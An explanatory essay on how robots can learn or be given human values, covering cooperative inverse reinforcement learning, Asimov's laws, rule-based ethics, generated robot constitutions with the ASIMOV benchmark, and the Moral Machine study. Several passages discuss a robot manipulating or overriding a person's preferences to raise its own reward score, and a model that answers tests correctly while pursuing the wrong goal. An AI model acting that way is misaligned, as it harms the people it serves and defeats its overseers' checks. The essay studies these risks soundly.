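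It is easier for a care robot to ask the woman for her reasons. If she answers, "I had those at lunch", the robot can check the dispenser. But speech is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. A robot that believes her answer assumes that she knows her reasons and reports them honestly. That assumption is usually good, but the engineers still have to build it into the robot.

### Making the person a teacher

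Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person acts as if she were alone. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identify two problems with this approach. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, but it should not adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. And a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot has been on the heat too long.

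Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe value alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ, but only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ. In each round, the players see the state of the world, act and observe each other's actions. The robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what the reward is. Because the robot's later actions depend on its beliefs about θ, both players benefit when the human teaches and the robot learns.

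A small game about office supplies illustrates this. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot then infers that she strongly prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

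Asking can be worthwhile for the same reason. When the woman pushes away her tablets, the robot may estimate that she is equally likely to be busy or not to want them. Answering a question takes her a few seconds and could improve what the robot does for many evenings. She could also teach the robot without being asked, for example by telling it to come back after the news.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. A simulated expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. A simulated teacher visited other good areas too, and the robot performed better afterwards. But the teacher was software that calculated how to teach, and people may not do so. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a 2018 survey, points out that teaching a robot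 optimally may be harder for a person than doing the task well, because teaching also requires thinking about how the robot learns.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exponentially reduced the computation needed to solve the game and dropped the assumption that the human is rational, though their simulated humans still taught the robot. Li and colleagues varied β, the simulated person's degree of rationality, in a simulated cooking game. At β = 0.5 the person chose almost at random and the robot never settled on her values. The robot also learned them less well at β = 10 than at β = 5. They suggest that a highly rational person takes fewer actions that teach the robot anything.

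### The scout experiment of 2022

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) was an influential early test with real people. In a computer game, 135 players each commanded three simulated robot scouts crossing an unknown map. The scouts had to balance four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring, and collecting resources. Each player was shown how much each goal mattered, as percentages, but the scouts had to infer them.

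In each round, every scout proposed a move, and the player accepted or rejected it. The learning method assumed that players would mostly accept moves that fitted the percentages. It also assumed players were trying to teach, so it took into account the feedback they could have given but didn't. Yuan and colleagues divided the players into three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals, another also saw a one-sentence explanation of each, and the last saw a fuller account of each proposal's benefits and drawbacks.

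The researchers compared the scouts' ranking of the goals with the true ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation reached 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones, but the last two did not differ significantly. A quarter of the way through the game, the scouts in all three groups had ranked at least 60% of the goals correctly. All the scouts used the same learning method, so the explanations must have worked by improving the players' feedback.

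Full explanations helped players understand what the scouts currently believed but did not increase trust, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination anyway. A correlation of 0.5 is also some way from agreement, and Yuan and colleagues had assigned the players their priorities. The experiment showed that robots can learn an assigned set of priorities from a short series of yes-or-no answers, especially when the robots give explanations.

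### Corrections, speech and comparisons with physical robots

More recent studies use physical robot arms, and some address the problem of β directly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes at varying distances from a laptop. The robot cannot tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it.

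One method gives each feature of the task, such as distance from the laptop, its own β. If a feature varies little across demonstrations, the person was probably controlling it. If an apparently relevant feature varies a lot, the robot names it, for example by saying, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. It then uses the new demonstrations to learn about that feature and the old ones for the rest.

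Merker and colleagues tried this kind of question with 12 people and a real Franka arm. The quality of the learned reward function rose by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed what it had learned. These changes are small, but the advantage of naming the feature was statistically clear. The researchers had the robot always name the right feature, so the study tested whether the question helped people teach. In separate simulations, they tested how well the robot could find the feature.

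People also reveal what they value when they interrupt a robot. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a Kinova arm as it picked up and placed objects. Their method assumes that the corrected movement is better than the one the robot had planned, though not necessarily the best possible. It also assumes that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse in the moments before the person stepped in.

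People's actions after they intervened were especially useful for inferring where they wanted the object to go. The moments before they intervened were better for predicting when they would do so, with an average error of about a second in the best tuning runs. The combined method worked about as well for people whose corrections it had never seen. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot, so it is unclear whether doing so would reduce the number of corrections people need to make.

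Words can carry more information than a push on the arm. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants typed corrections to teach a robot preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics. They watched a simulation because some competing methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers then combined the typed corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a physical Franka arm, and their method learned the intended reward function by the end of the sequence.

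Another approach is to show people two movements and ask which they prefer. In *CRED* (2026), each participant made six such comparisons per task, and the researchers then ran the learned reward functions on physical robots. Comparisons require little skill, but *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which concerns assistive robots for people with paralysis, warns that making many of them can exhaust users with motor impairments. Another difficulty is that a preference about one feature can depend on another. Someone may prefer a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, yet hate a fast, silent robot because it startles her.

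People may also judge how a movement looks instead of what it achieves. Five volunteers compared pairs of movements for *Residual Reward Models* (2025). In the kind of pair the paper illustrates, most preferred the lower-scoring movement because the other looked clumsy or indirect. But the screen displayed the scores as a tiebreaker, which may have influenced some choices.

Most of these studies with people share a limitation with the scout game. To check whether a robot has learned the right reward function, researchers need to know what that function is, so they usually choose it themselves. Merker and colleagues told participants to keep the mug upright and away from the laptop. Participants in *CRED* heard that driving over grass might use more energy. The results are good evidence that robots can learn a goal somebody already has clearly in mind, but much weaker evidence that a robot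 could discover what a woman values about living alone, where nobody has a known answer to check the robot's against.

### Where learning breaks down

Even a robot with a good estimate of β can change the behaviour it learns from. Suppose the care robot wrongly concludes that the woman values ease, and starts bringing her cup to her before she can stand up. After a few months she may have stopped getting up for it, from habit or because her legs are weaker. Her preference will then have adapted to the robot, and the log of her behaviour will support the robot's mistaken conclusion.

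Researchers increasingly recognise that machines' actions may shape the values those machines are supposed to serve. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and concludes, partly for this reason, that alignment is an ongoing process between people and machines. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) likewise argues that values and behaviour continually change each other.

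A robot that maximises its estimate of someone's reward may have an incentive to change her. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that assigns a small probability to a reward function that is very easy to satisfy. The machine can sometimes raise its expected score by pushing the person into behaviour that satisfies that function. They say that a machine *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves that function badly. By this definition, failing to correct her ordinary mistakes also counts as overriding, and taking control from her could count as an improvement. They acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet include self-determination, which the woman would be defending by fetching her own cup. As a precaution, the robot could keep leaving the choice to her on some mornings, so that its log continues to contain real choices.

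Bystanders cause a different problem, because the robot may never observe their choices. One of the features in Merker and colleagues' task was the arm's distance from a person near the table. The robot learned how much that distance mattered to the *demonstrator*, without input from the person the arm might hit. A care robot could similarly learn a great deal about the woman but nothing about the neighbour who hears it through the wall at night. Her daughter might influence the robot only by sending it instructions.

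The basic cooperative game does not solve this because it has only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left groups with competing aims to future work. Makers can look for affected people before they sell the robot, and Tzeng and Dignum point to design methods that study the values of indirect stakeholders as well as users. But makers still have to decide whose behaviour counts as evidence. Gabriel asks, for example, whether a machine should learn from everyone or leave out people who are plainly unethical. Even with good evidence about everyone, the robot would need a way to combine their values.

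Finally, a robot may learn what a person wants rather than what they value. Tzeng and Dignum note that different values can lead to the same behaviour and that people make short-term compromises without giving up their values. The woman might fetch her own cup because she values independence, but she might also want the exercise or dislike having a machine near her tea. If the robot's only hypotheses are independence and ease, it will become confident in one of them even if her reason is something else. Wang and Fitzgerald cite earlier research in which robots estimate whether their current model can explain a correction. This can show that the robot's hypotheses are incomplete, but somebody still has to work out what is missing.

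Even with more data, a robot could not infer values from wants, because what people do cannot establish what is right. After a month of refusals, the care robot might be 99% sure that the woman does not want her tablets, which would help it predict what she will do tomorrow evening. But it could not work out from her refusals whether a clear-headed adult's refusal should settle the matter, or whether her daughter has any right to hear about it.

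## Writing values down as rules for the robot

A robot's designers can decide themselves whether a refusal should be final, and give the robot that decision as a rule. The nurse can read a written rule, the daughter can object to it, and an engineer can change it without retraining the robot. But designers have to foresee how their rules will interact, because a few sensible rules can together forbid everything the robot could do.

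### Asimov's laws and the robot that ran in circles

The best-known rules for robots come from fiction. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, built three laws into his robots' brains:

1. A robot may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

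Asimov addressed these laws to the robots themselves, whereas many real codes of conduct address the people who make and use robots.

In the story, two engineers on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that shields their station from the sun. They send a robot called Speedy to collect some from a pool seventeen miles away, and five hours later it has not come back. They find it circling the pool and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan.

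One of the engineers, Donovan, gave the order casually, so the Second Law pulls Speedy towards the pool only weakly. Speedy is an expensive model, so its makers have strengthened the Third Law to protect it. A gas near the pool corrodes iron, and the danger grows as Speedy approaches. Speedy circles the pool at the distance where the two laws balance. The engineers try to drive it away by throwing chemicals that give off more of the gas, but Speedy retreats to a new point of balance and drifts back as the gas clears. Finally the other engineer, Powell, walks out into sunlight that will soon kill him. The First Law outweighs the other two, and Speedy carries him to safety.

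Asimov's robots treat each law as a force whose strength varies with the urgency of the order and the size of the danger. This can save a costly machine from destroying itself on a trivial errand, but it also allows two laws to cancel out, which is how Speedy got stuck. If the laws were strictly ranked, any order would have outranked self-protection, and Speedy would have walked into the gas.

Strict ranking prevents that kind of tie but not a tie within a single law. Suppose the daughter tells the care robot to report missed doses, and her mother tells it not to. Both orders come from human beings, and the Second Law does not rank one person above another.

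The laws are also too vague to settle what the robot should do about the tablets. If its designers count a missed dose as harm, the First Law forbids the robot to stand by, and it must disregard the woman's order to take the tablets away. If they do not, the robot obeys her and never raises the subject again. The designers would have to settle the moral question before they could apply the laws.

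### A robot with two people to rescue

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) write in *Towards an Ethical Robot* that nobody has seriously proposed building the Three Laws into real robots. But they built a robot that behaves much as the First Law requires in one simple situation, where the robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot simulates each action it could take next and scores the danger to itself and to the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

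| Robot's next action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed before the person reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the person. In the table, it turns right and causes a minor collision to prevent a fatal fall.

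Winfield and colleagues tested the rule with small wheeled robots, one of which played the person. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Twice a second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible actions over the next ten seconds, using the robots' positions from a tracking system. The ethical robot intercepted the other robot every time.

The researchers then added another robot as a second "person", at the same distance from the hole. In a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs. The ethical robot rescued one "person" in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. These counts match the published paper, which reports at least one rescue in about 58% of runs and two in 9%.

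In the 14 failures, the ethical robot had time to save one of the two "people". Videos showed it starting towards one, then detecting the danger to the other and changing course, until it was too late to save either. The successes depended on luck. The robots never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the simulation sometimes flagged one danger slightly before the other.

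A tie-breaking rule would have been easy to add. A reader of Winfield's post quoted a later Asimov novel, *The Robots of Dawn*, in which robots choose at random between equally bad options and then stick to their choice. Winfield and colleagues left such a rule out because they thought it should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That is a good reason for engineers not to decide whether to rescue a child before an adult, but a weaker reason for letting a robot abandon a rescue halfway. A rule to finish any rescue it starts would favour nobody in advance and would probably have saved someone in most of the failed runs.

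The rule is less suitable for the care robot because it puts physical danger above everything else. If a missed dose scores 1 for danger and a dose hidden in jam scores 0, the robot hides the tablets. The calculation does not include the woman's refusal. Designers could add a column for it, but they would have to decide how many points of danger a refusal is worth.

### Testing a plan before the robot may use it

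Winfield's method relies on predicted consequences, which a robot can simulate. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, he says it is much harder to work out how to build a robot that follows duties. Kim and colleagues propose a way to do this with formal logic, testing the reasons for an action as well as its results.

Kim and colleagues start with an *action plan*, written C(a) ⇒ A(a), which means that an agent *a* takes the reasons C to justify the action A. For a robot, the agent is whoever designed its software. The reasons should be as general as the agent's actual justification. In one example, a thief who steals a watch would have stolen a pen for the same reasons, so his plan covers any item on display.

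An ethical plan has to pass tests of generalisation, respect for autonomy, and utility. Each test produces a *test proposition* that must be true for the plan to be ethical. Observation helps to show whether the proposition is true.

**Generalisation.** A plan passes if

◇P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

Here ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that", P means "it is physically possible that", ∀x means "for everyone", and ∧ means "and". The agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while the agent's own reasons still held and it still acted on them. Kim and colleagues give the example of an ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip because it gets them there sooner. If all ambulance drivers did this, other drivers might learn to ignore sirens. The siren would then no longer save time, and the plan would fail.

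Suppose the care robot's designer writes a plan for the robot to tell the woman's daughter about a missed dose if the robot can see that the woman missed it and the daughter wants to know. If every care robot did this, patients who wanted privacy might pretend to swallow their tablets and hide them under a cushion. The robots could then no longer see which doses patients had missed, so the plan would fail in the same way as the siren. The designer could look for evidence of this by asking patients what they would do, or by studying homes where robots already report to relatives.

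**Respect for autonomy.** A plan should not conflict with another person's ethical plan unless that person has given informed consent. The agent's plan is consistent with person *b*'s plan, C′(b) ⇒ A′(b), if

◇P( A(a) ∧ A′(b) ) ∨ ◇¬P( C(a) ∧ C′(b) )

The symbol ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". The agent must be able to believe either that both actions could happen or that the reasons for them could never apply at the same time.

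A robot that hides tablets in jam fails this test, even if it passes the generalisation test. The woman plans to go without the tablets if she doesn't want them, and the robot plans to put them in her jam if she refuses. She cannot both go without the tablets and swallow them. Her reasons and the robot's can easily apply on the same evening, so neither half of the formula is true.

Coercion sometimes passes the test. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, a woman starts to cross the road to catch a bus, and a bystander pulls her out of the path of a car she has not noticed. She planned to cross only if no cars were coming, and the bystander pulled her back because one was. Their reasons could never apply at the same time, so the bystander did not violate her autonomy.

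The care robot could face a similar case. Suppose the woman refuses her tablets only because she thinks she had them at lunch, but the dispenser shows that she didn't. She plans to refuse them if she has already had them, and the robot plans to hide them in her jam if she hasn't. The reasons for the two plans contradict each other, so the test allows the robot to hide the tablets, even though it could tell her about her mistake instead. The designer can correct this by also recognising her plan to decide for herself what she swallows. The test covers all of her ethical plans, so it protects her fully only if the designer knows what they are.

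Telling the daughter conflicts with her mother's plan to keep missed doses between herself and the nurse. It is less clear whether the robot's silence wrongs the daughter. Silence doesn't conflict with her plan if she only means to phone whenever she hears of a missed dose. But if she plans to keep track of every dose, the two women's plans can't both succeed. The formula shows this conflict but offers no obvious way to decide whose plan deserves protection.

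**Utility.** The agent must be able to believe that the plan does at least as much good overall, for everyone it affects, as any other available plan:

u(C(a), A(a)) ≥ u(C(a), A′(a))

Here u measures the total expected benefit, and A′ is any alternative that passes the other two tests. The robot could take the tray away and record the missed dose for the nurse, or it could also offer the tablets again after the news. The second option probably does more good if the robot has learned that the woman usually accepts them at that time. The jam is still ruled out, even if it would benefit her health more, because it failed the autonomy test.

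This protection has a gap. Kim and colleagues do not count interference with an *unethical* plan as a violation of autonomy, which is why people may stop an attacker. But a plan can also be unethical because it fails the utility test. If the tablets make the woman dizzy, she can rationally believe that refusing them does more good than harm. If she admits that they help her and refuses out of irritation, her plan might fail the test, and she would lose her protection against the jam. A designer could prevent this by counting her independence as a large benefit, but the logic does not specify how large.

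This method has a clear advantage over scoring danger, because anyone who disagrees with the robot can find the exact reason or factual claim they dispute. However, the part of the system that makes ethical decisions must consist of explicit if–then rules. Kim and colleagues consider this feasible, noting that even an ordinary car runs on more than 100,000 lines of code, but they do not try to settle whether such rules can handle real life. The rules would have to cover the woman's plans as well as the robot's, and a model that turns camera images directly into movements has no list of plans to test.

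### Constitutions in ordinary language

Robot constitutions are lists of behavioural rules, written in ordinary language rather than formal logic, that designers give to the AI model directing a robot. The model interprets the words, so designers do not have to define every term.

Google DeepMind used an early robot constitution with a fleet of robots in its offices, described by Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four buildings, to collect training data. The robots chose many of these tasks without a person specifying each one, so the researchers needed a way to exclude bad choices. They wrote four kinds of rules:

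- *Foundational* rules adapted Asimov's laws.
- *Safety* rules discouraged tasks that involved people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment.
- *Embodiment* rules described the robot's physical limits, such as how much it could lift and the fact that it had only one arm.
- An optional *guidance* rule told the robot to follow a particular human command.

One model described what the robot's camera showed. A language model then read the description and the constitution and proposed tasks. Its proposals did not always follow the rules, so the researchers had a language model check each one against the constitution. This model either chose a method for carrying out the task or gave a reason to reject it. In one example, it rejected a task that needed two arms.

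Ahn and colleagues did not treat these rules as a guarantee of safety. They added conventional robot safety controls and had each person supervise three to five mobile robots at a time. The rules also suited a particular job. They would prevent a care robot from handing someone a glass of water, because they required robots to avoid people and fragile objects.

Hand-written rules leave out whatever their writers fail to imagine. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet and colleagues therefore had AI models identify what could go wrong in pictures of real scenes and write rules to prevent it. *SciFi-Benchmark*, by three members of the team (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), used a similar method to write rules from a model's knowledge of 824 films, television programmes, novels and scientific books about AI and robots.

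This produces thousands of rules, many of them redundant and some of them bad. The science-fiction project alone had more than 13,000. To merge them, a program takes one candidate at a time, uses a model to check it for ethical problems, and discards it if there are any. Otherwise, the model compares the candidate with each rule already in the constitution, and where two overlap, the program keeps the more important one. Finally, the model ranks the remaining rules by importance. In building one constitution of 128 rules, the program rejected 1,446 candidates for overlap and 579 for ethical problems, and accepted about 6%.

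The model compares rules only in pairs, a limitation that Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge. A care robot might have three rules: never leave medicine unattended, never stay in a room after someone asks it to go, and never carry medicine out of the room without the nurse's permission. Each rule looks harmless, and the robot can follow any two of them together. But if the woman says "Get out" while it is holding her tablets, it must break one of the three and, like Speedy, has no acceptable way forward.

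The researchers also have a model amend the rules. In the image-based method, the model looks for a counterexample, a situation in which following the rule would be wrong, and rewrites the rule to handle it. For example, a rule might forbid the care robot to give the woman tablets she has refused. If the counterexample is that she asks for them an hour later, the amended rule would allow the robot to give them to her in that case. The model can then look for a counterexample to the new rule.

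In the science-fiction method, researchers ask a model directly for a rule's ethical problems. One rule, from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, forbade a robot to start violence against people except in immediate self-defence. The model identified that a robot could use this exception to justify hurting someone. After five amendments, the rule forbade self-defence that posed any risk of harm to a person. This is a clear improvement, but not every amendment is, so the researchers needed a way to measure whether a revised constitution worked better.

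### What the ASIMOV benchmark measured

The ASIMOV benchmark is a collection of questions about what a robot should and shouldn't do. Its sources include pictures of real scenes, hospital reports of injuries, and science fiction. The researchers used text and image generators to expand this material to about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. People labelled only a small part of it, and the scores are based on 1,140 human labels. A score is the percentage of cases in which the model's answer about whether an action is desirable matches the human label.

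The researchers tested each constitution in two settings. In the normal setting, the model just answered the questions. In the other, they told the model to invert its sense of good and bad, to see whether a constitution could still guide a model that someone had tampered with.

Without a constitution, the model scored 83.6% in the normal setting. The constitution with the highest average across both settings averaged 84.3%. It scored 87.7% in the normal setting, so it scored about 81% in the inverted setting. Some short constitutions scored as high as 88.8% in the normal setting. Asimov's laws averaged 75.1%, and ten amendments reduced this to 67.7%.

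The 4.1-point improvement in the normal setting is based on an uneven comparison. The researchers asked models with a constitution whether an action violated it, but they asked models without one whether the action was desirable, since those models had no rules to check it against. The second question is vaguer and probably harder, so some of the improvement may come from the change of question.

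*SciFi-Benchmark* has the same problem, but its published results show the effect of different constitutions more clearly. Three people judged 264 possible answers to 51 dilemmas, and the main scores use the 189 answers on which they all agreed. These scores are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024.

| Constitution | Normal setting | Inverted setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
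| One sentence about doing what is best for humanity | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 32 generated rules, chosen at random | 94.2% | 78.3% |
| 128 generated rules, merged and amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

Asimov's Three Laws scored 95.8% after a model had amended them once. Sermanet and colleagues credit generated constitutions with the rise from 79.4% to that score, but the 32 generated rules scored 94.2%, a difference of three answers out of 189. Since the researchers tried 182 constitutions on the same small set of answers, a lead that small could easily be luck.

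That single amendment had a larger effect on Asimov's laws, which gained nine correct answers in the normal setting and lost 49 in the inverted one. An engineer who tested the new version only under normal conditions would have thought it was better. On average, constitutions improved most with two rounds of amendment, by 3.7 percentage points, but some got worse. Anyone who lets a model revise a robot's rules therefore needs to test every revision, including with a misbehaving model.

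The science-fiction scores probably overstate how well the model handles hard cases. Using only unanimous answers removes most of the real dilemmas, and three people are a very small sample. The model had also written the questions from its memory of the stories, so it may have recognised them. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge all of this and say future work should use more judges and more contested answers.

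In an automated survey of science fiction, Sermanet and colleagues found that machines most often made bad decisions because they had misinterpreted their instructions. Modern models rarely chose such decisions, so the researchers think a broadly capable AI is unlikely to misunderstand people so crudely. The scores do show that a model can recognise a bad interpretation when it reads one. But Wiener warned about the purpose a machine acts on, and a machine could identify the right answer in a test and still pursue the wrong goal.

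Both benchmarks' percentages measure judgements about text and images, not a robot's physical conduct, although the researchers did demonstrate a robot rejecting actions that broke its constitution. A model may correctly answer that a robot should not leave tablets where a child can reach them. In the woman's flat, it would also have to notice the grandchild, recognise the tablets, and put them in a locked drawer without dropping them. Later versions of the benchmark come closer to testing this. They include ASIMOV-Agentic, which Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes as a test of several AI systems that control a robot together.

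The models are also old. A current model might score higher without a constitution, which would leave less room for rules to help in the normal setting. Constitutions would still have some use, because the largest differences appeared when the researchers told the model to invert its values.

### General rules, specific rules and who should choose them

The benefit of a detailed constitution is clearest in the inverted setting. A single sentence about what is best for humanity worked well as long as the model had a normal sense of what "best" means, but when the researchers inverted that sense, the score fell below chance. Asimov's laws held up better, perhaps because "injure" and "obey" are slightly less open to interpretation.

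Sermanet and colleagues suggest that a specific rule still works when a model's values are inverted, because the model can apply it without deciding what is good. Their example is a rule that a robot must not leave a fenced area. Such a model can still tell which side of the fence it is on. For the care robot, "lock refused tablets in the dispenser" is also specific, whereas "act in her best interests" leaves almost everything to the model's judgment.

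Specific rules have gaps, however. Suppose the woman refuses a tablet because it is a different colour from usual. Locking it away follows the rule, but it doesn't prompt anyone to check whether the pharmacist made a mistake. A general rule about protecting her health might lead the robot to ask the nurse. Adding a specific rule for every such case would make the constitution very long.

The science-fiction constitution with the best average had 128 rules and more than 309,000 characters, about as long as a short novel. It scored almost the same in both settings, but few nurses or daughters would read it, and a model takes longer to respond if it has to process that much text before every decision. Sermanet and colleagues would prefer the shortest constitution that performs well. They think the right amount of detail depends on where the robot works. The fence rule suits a factory, while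 a general-purpose robot may need broader rules.

A reasonable design for the care robot would combine specific and general rules. Specific rules could cover the few things that must hold even if the model's judgement fails, such as where the tablets go after a refusal. General rules could cover the rest, and the robot could be told to ask the nurse when rules conflict. Neither benchmark tested a constitution built this way for a home, so its advantages are still a guess.

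Designers would also have to decide who may write and change the rules. Sermanet and colleagues generated their constitutions for research and say that nobody should use them on real robots until committees of people and relevant experts have reviewed them. One reason is that an innocent-looking rule, such as their one-sentence rule about self-defence, can hide a philosophical dilemma.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* recommends constitutions as a format, because people can read and change them, but does not propose one constitution for every robot. Its project page explains that rules need to fit different legal, cultural and administrative settings. If people in two countries disagree about whether to tell the daughter, their care robots could follow different rules. Both constitutions could be clear, free of conflicts and easy for a model to follow, and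 a benchmark labelled by people in one country could still mark the other country's robot as wrong.

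## How far people disagree about what a robot should do

People in two countries may agree about right and wrong and still give their care robots different rules about the daughter. People in one country may believe that a missed tablet is more dangerous, which is a belief a doctor can correct. Medical knowledge can't settle a disagreement about whether a mother owes her daughter an explanation. So anyone who writes rules for a robot needs to know what people disagree about, as well as how many disagree.

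### Five disagreements over one tray of tablets

Suppose the 82-year-old woman, her daughter and the nurse meet to decide what the robot should do after a refusal. They could disagree about several things at once:

- *Facts.* The daughter thinks one missed dose could cause a stroke. The nurse thinks it will probably do no harm.
- *Weight.* All three care about the woman's health and her independence, but the daughter would give up more independence for a small gain in health.
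- *Principles.* The nurse holds that nobody may override a clear-headed adult's refusal, however good the result. The daughter judges each case by how it is likely to turn out.
- *Who counts.* The daughter thinks her own worry is a reason for the robot to call her. Her mother thinks that only the patient's interests matter.
- *Who decides.* The woman says it is her body, the daughter says she pays for the robot, and the nurse points to the care plan.

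Better information can end a disagreement over facts, at least if everyone trusts the same evidence. It can also make a moral disagreement stop mattering for a while. Once the nurse has explained that a single missed dose is nearly harmless, the daughter may no longer want a call that evening, although she still weighs health against independence as she did before. After a fortnight of refusals, the risk to health is greater and the disagreement returns.

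Moral disagreement is what may remain once people agree on the facts, and the other four items on the list can all remain. Evidence that reports to relatives help patients take their tablets would impress the daughter, but the nurse would still object to breaking a confidence. People easily overlook the questions of who counts and who decides, because somebody has usually answered them before the discussion starts. An essay on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva calls selecting whose preferences to include "a moral and political choice".

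### Forty million decisions about a car without brakes

The largest study of how people want machines to handle moral dilemmas concerned driverless cars. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that people in 233 countries and territories made on a website available in ten languages. In each scenario, a car with failed brakes will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer.

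The scenarios varied nine factors: whether the potential victims were humans or pets, many or few, young or old, female or male, fit or unfit, of high or low social status, crossing legally or illegally, and pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car had to swerve to save them. Several factors changed at once, so the researchers estimated the effect of each by averaging over the others. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old. When the choice was between the two, respondents therefore spared the young about three times in four.

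The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare people who crossed legally, people of high status, fit people and women. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. Nearly half a million visitors gave details about themselves. The researchers examined six characteristics, including age, income, politics and religion, and none of them reversed a preference.

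Countries differed more, and the researchers grouped 130 of them into three clusters by the similarity of their answers. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some places under French influence. Preferences for saving the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets, and a stronger preference for saving women and physically fit people.

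The clusters differ mainly in how much weight they give each preference. Awad and colleagues took some encouragement from that and offered the three strongest preferences as a starting point for discussing a universal machine ethics. But even differences in weight can change a policy. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) point out in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* that in Eastern regions the preference for sparing people who cross legally was stronger than the preference for sparing the young. In Southern regions, high status counted for nearly as much as youth. Averages also hide disagreement within a country, since many decisions go against even a strong average preference for sparing the young.

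The website's country profiles can make the differences look larger than they are, because they rescale each preference so that the country where it is weakest scores 0 and the country where it is strongest scores 1. On this scale, Japan scores 0.00 for saving more lives and the United States 0.68. Japan's score means only that the preference was weakest there among 117 countries, and visitors from Japan may still have clearly preferred to save more people. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) applies these scores to non-fatal dilemmas for social robots, which differ greatly from the question the visitors answered.

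### When people may choose equal treatment

The visitors to the website were not a representative sample. Most of those who gave details about themselves were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. This may matter less than it seems, because when the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the US population, the direction and order of almost every effect stayed the same.

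A bigger problem was that visitors had to kill one group or the other, so they could not say that a car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one factor at a time. Of the participants who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but when others could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9% did so. In another study, of 993 Americans, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, over one that also considered who they were.

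The website did not ask about race, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that leaving it out was itself an ethical choice. Bigman and Gray add that a forced choice between Black and white pedestrians might reveal racial bias but would not show that people want racist cars.

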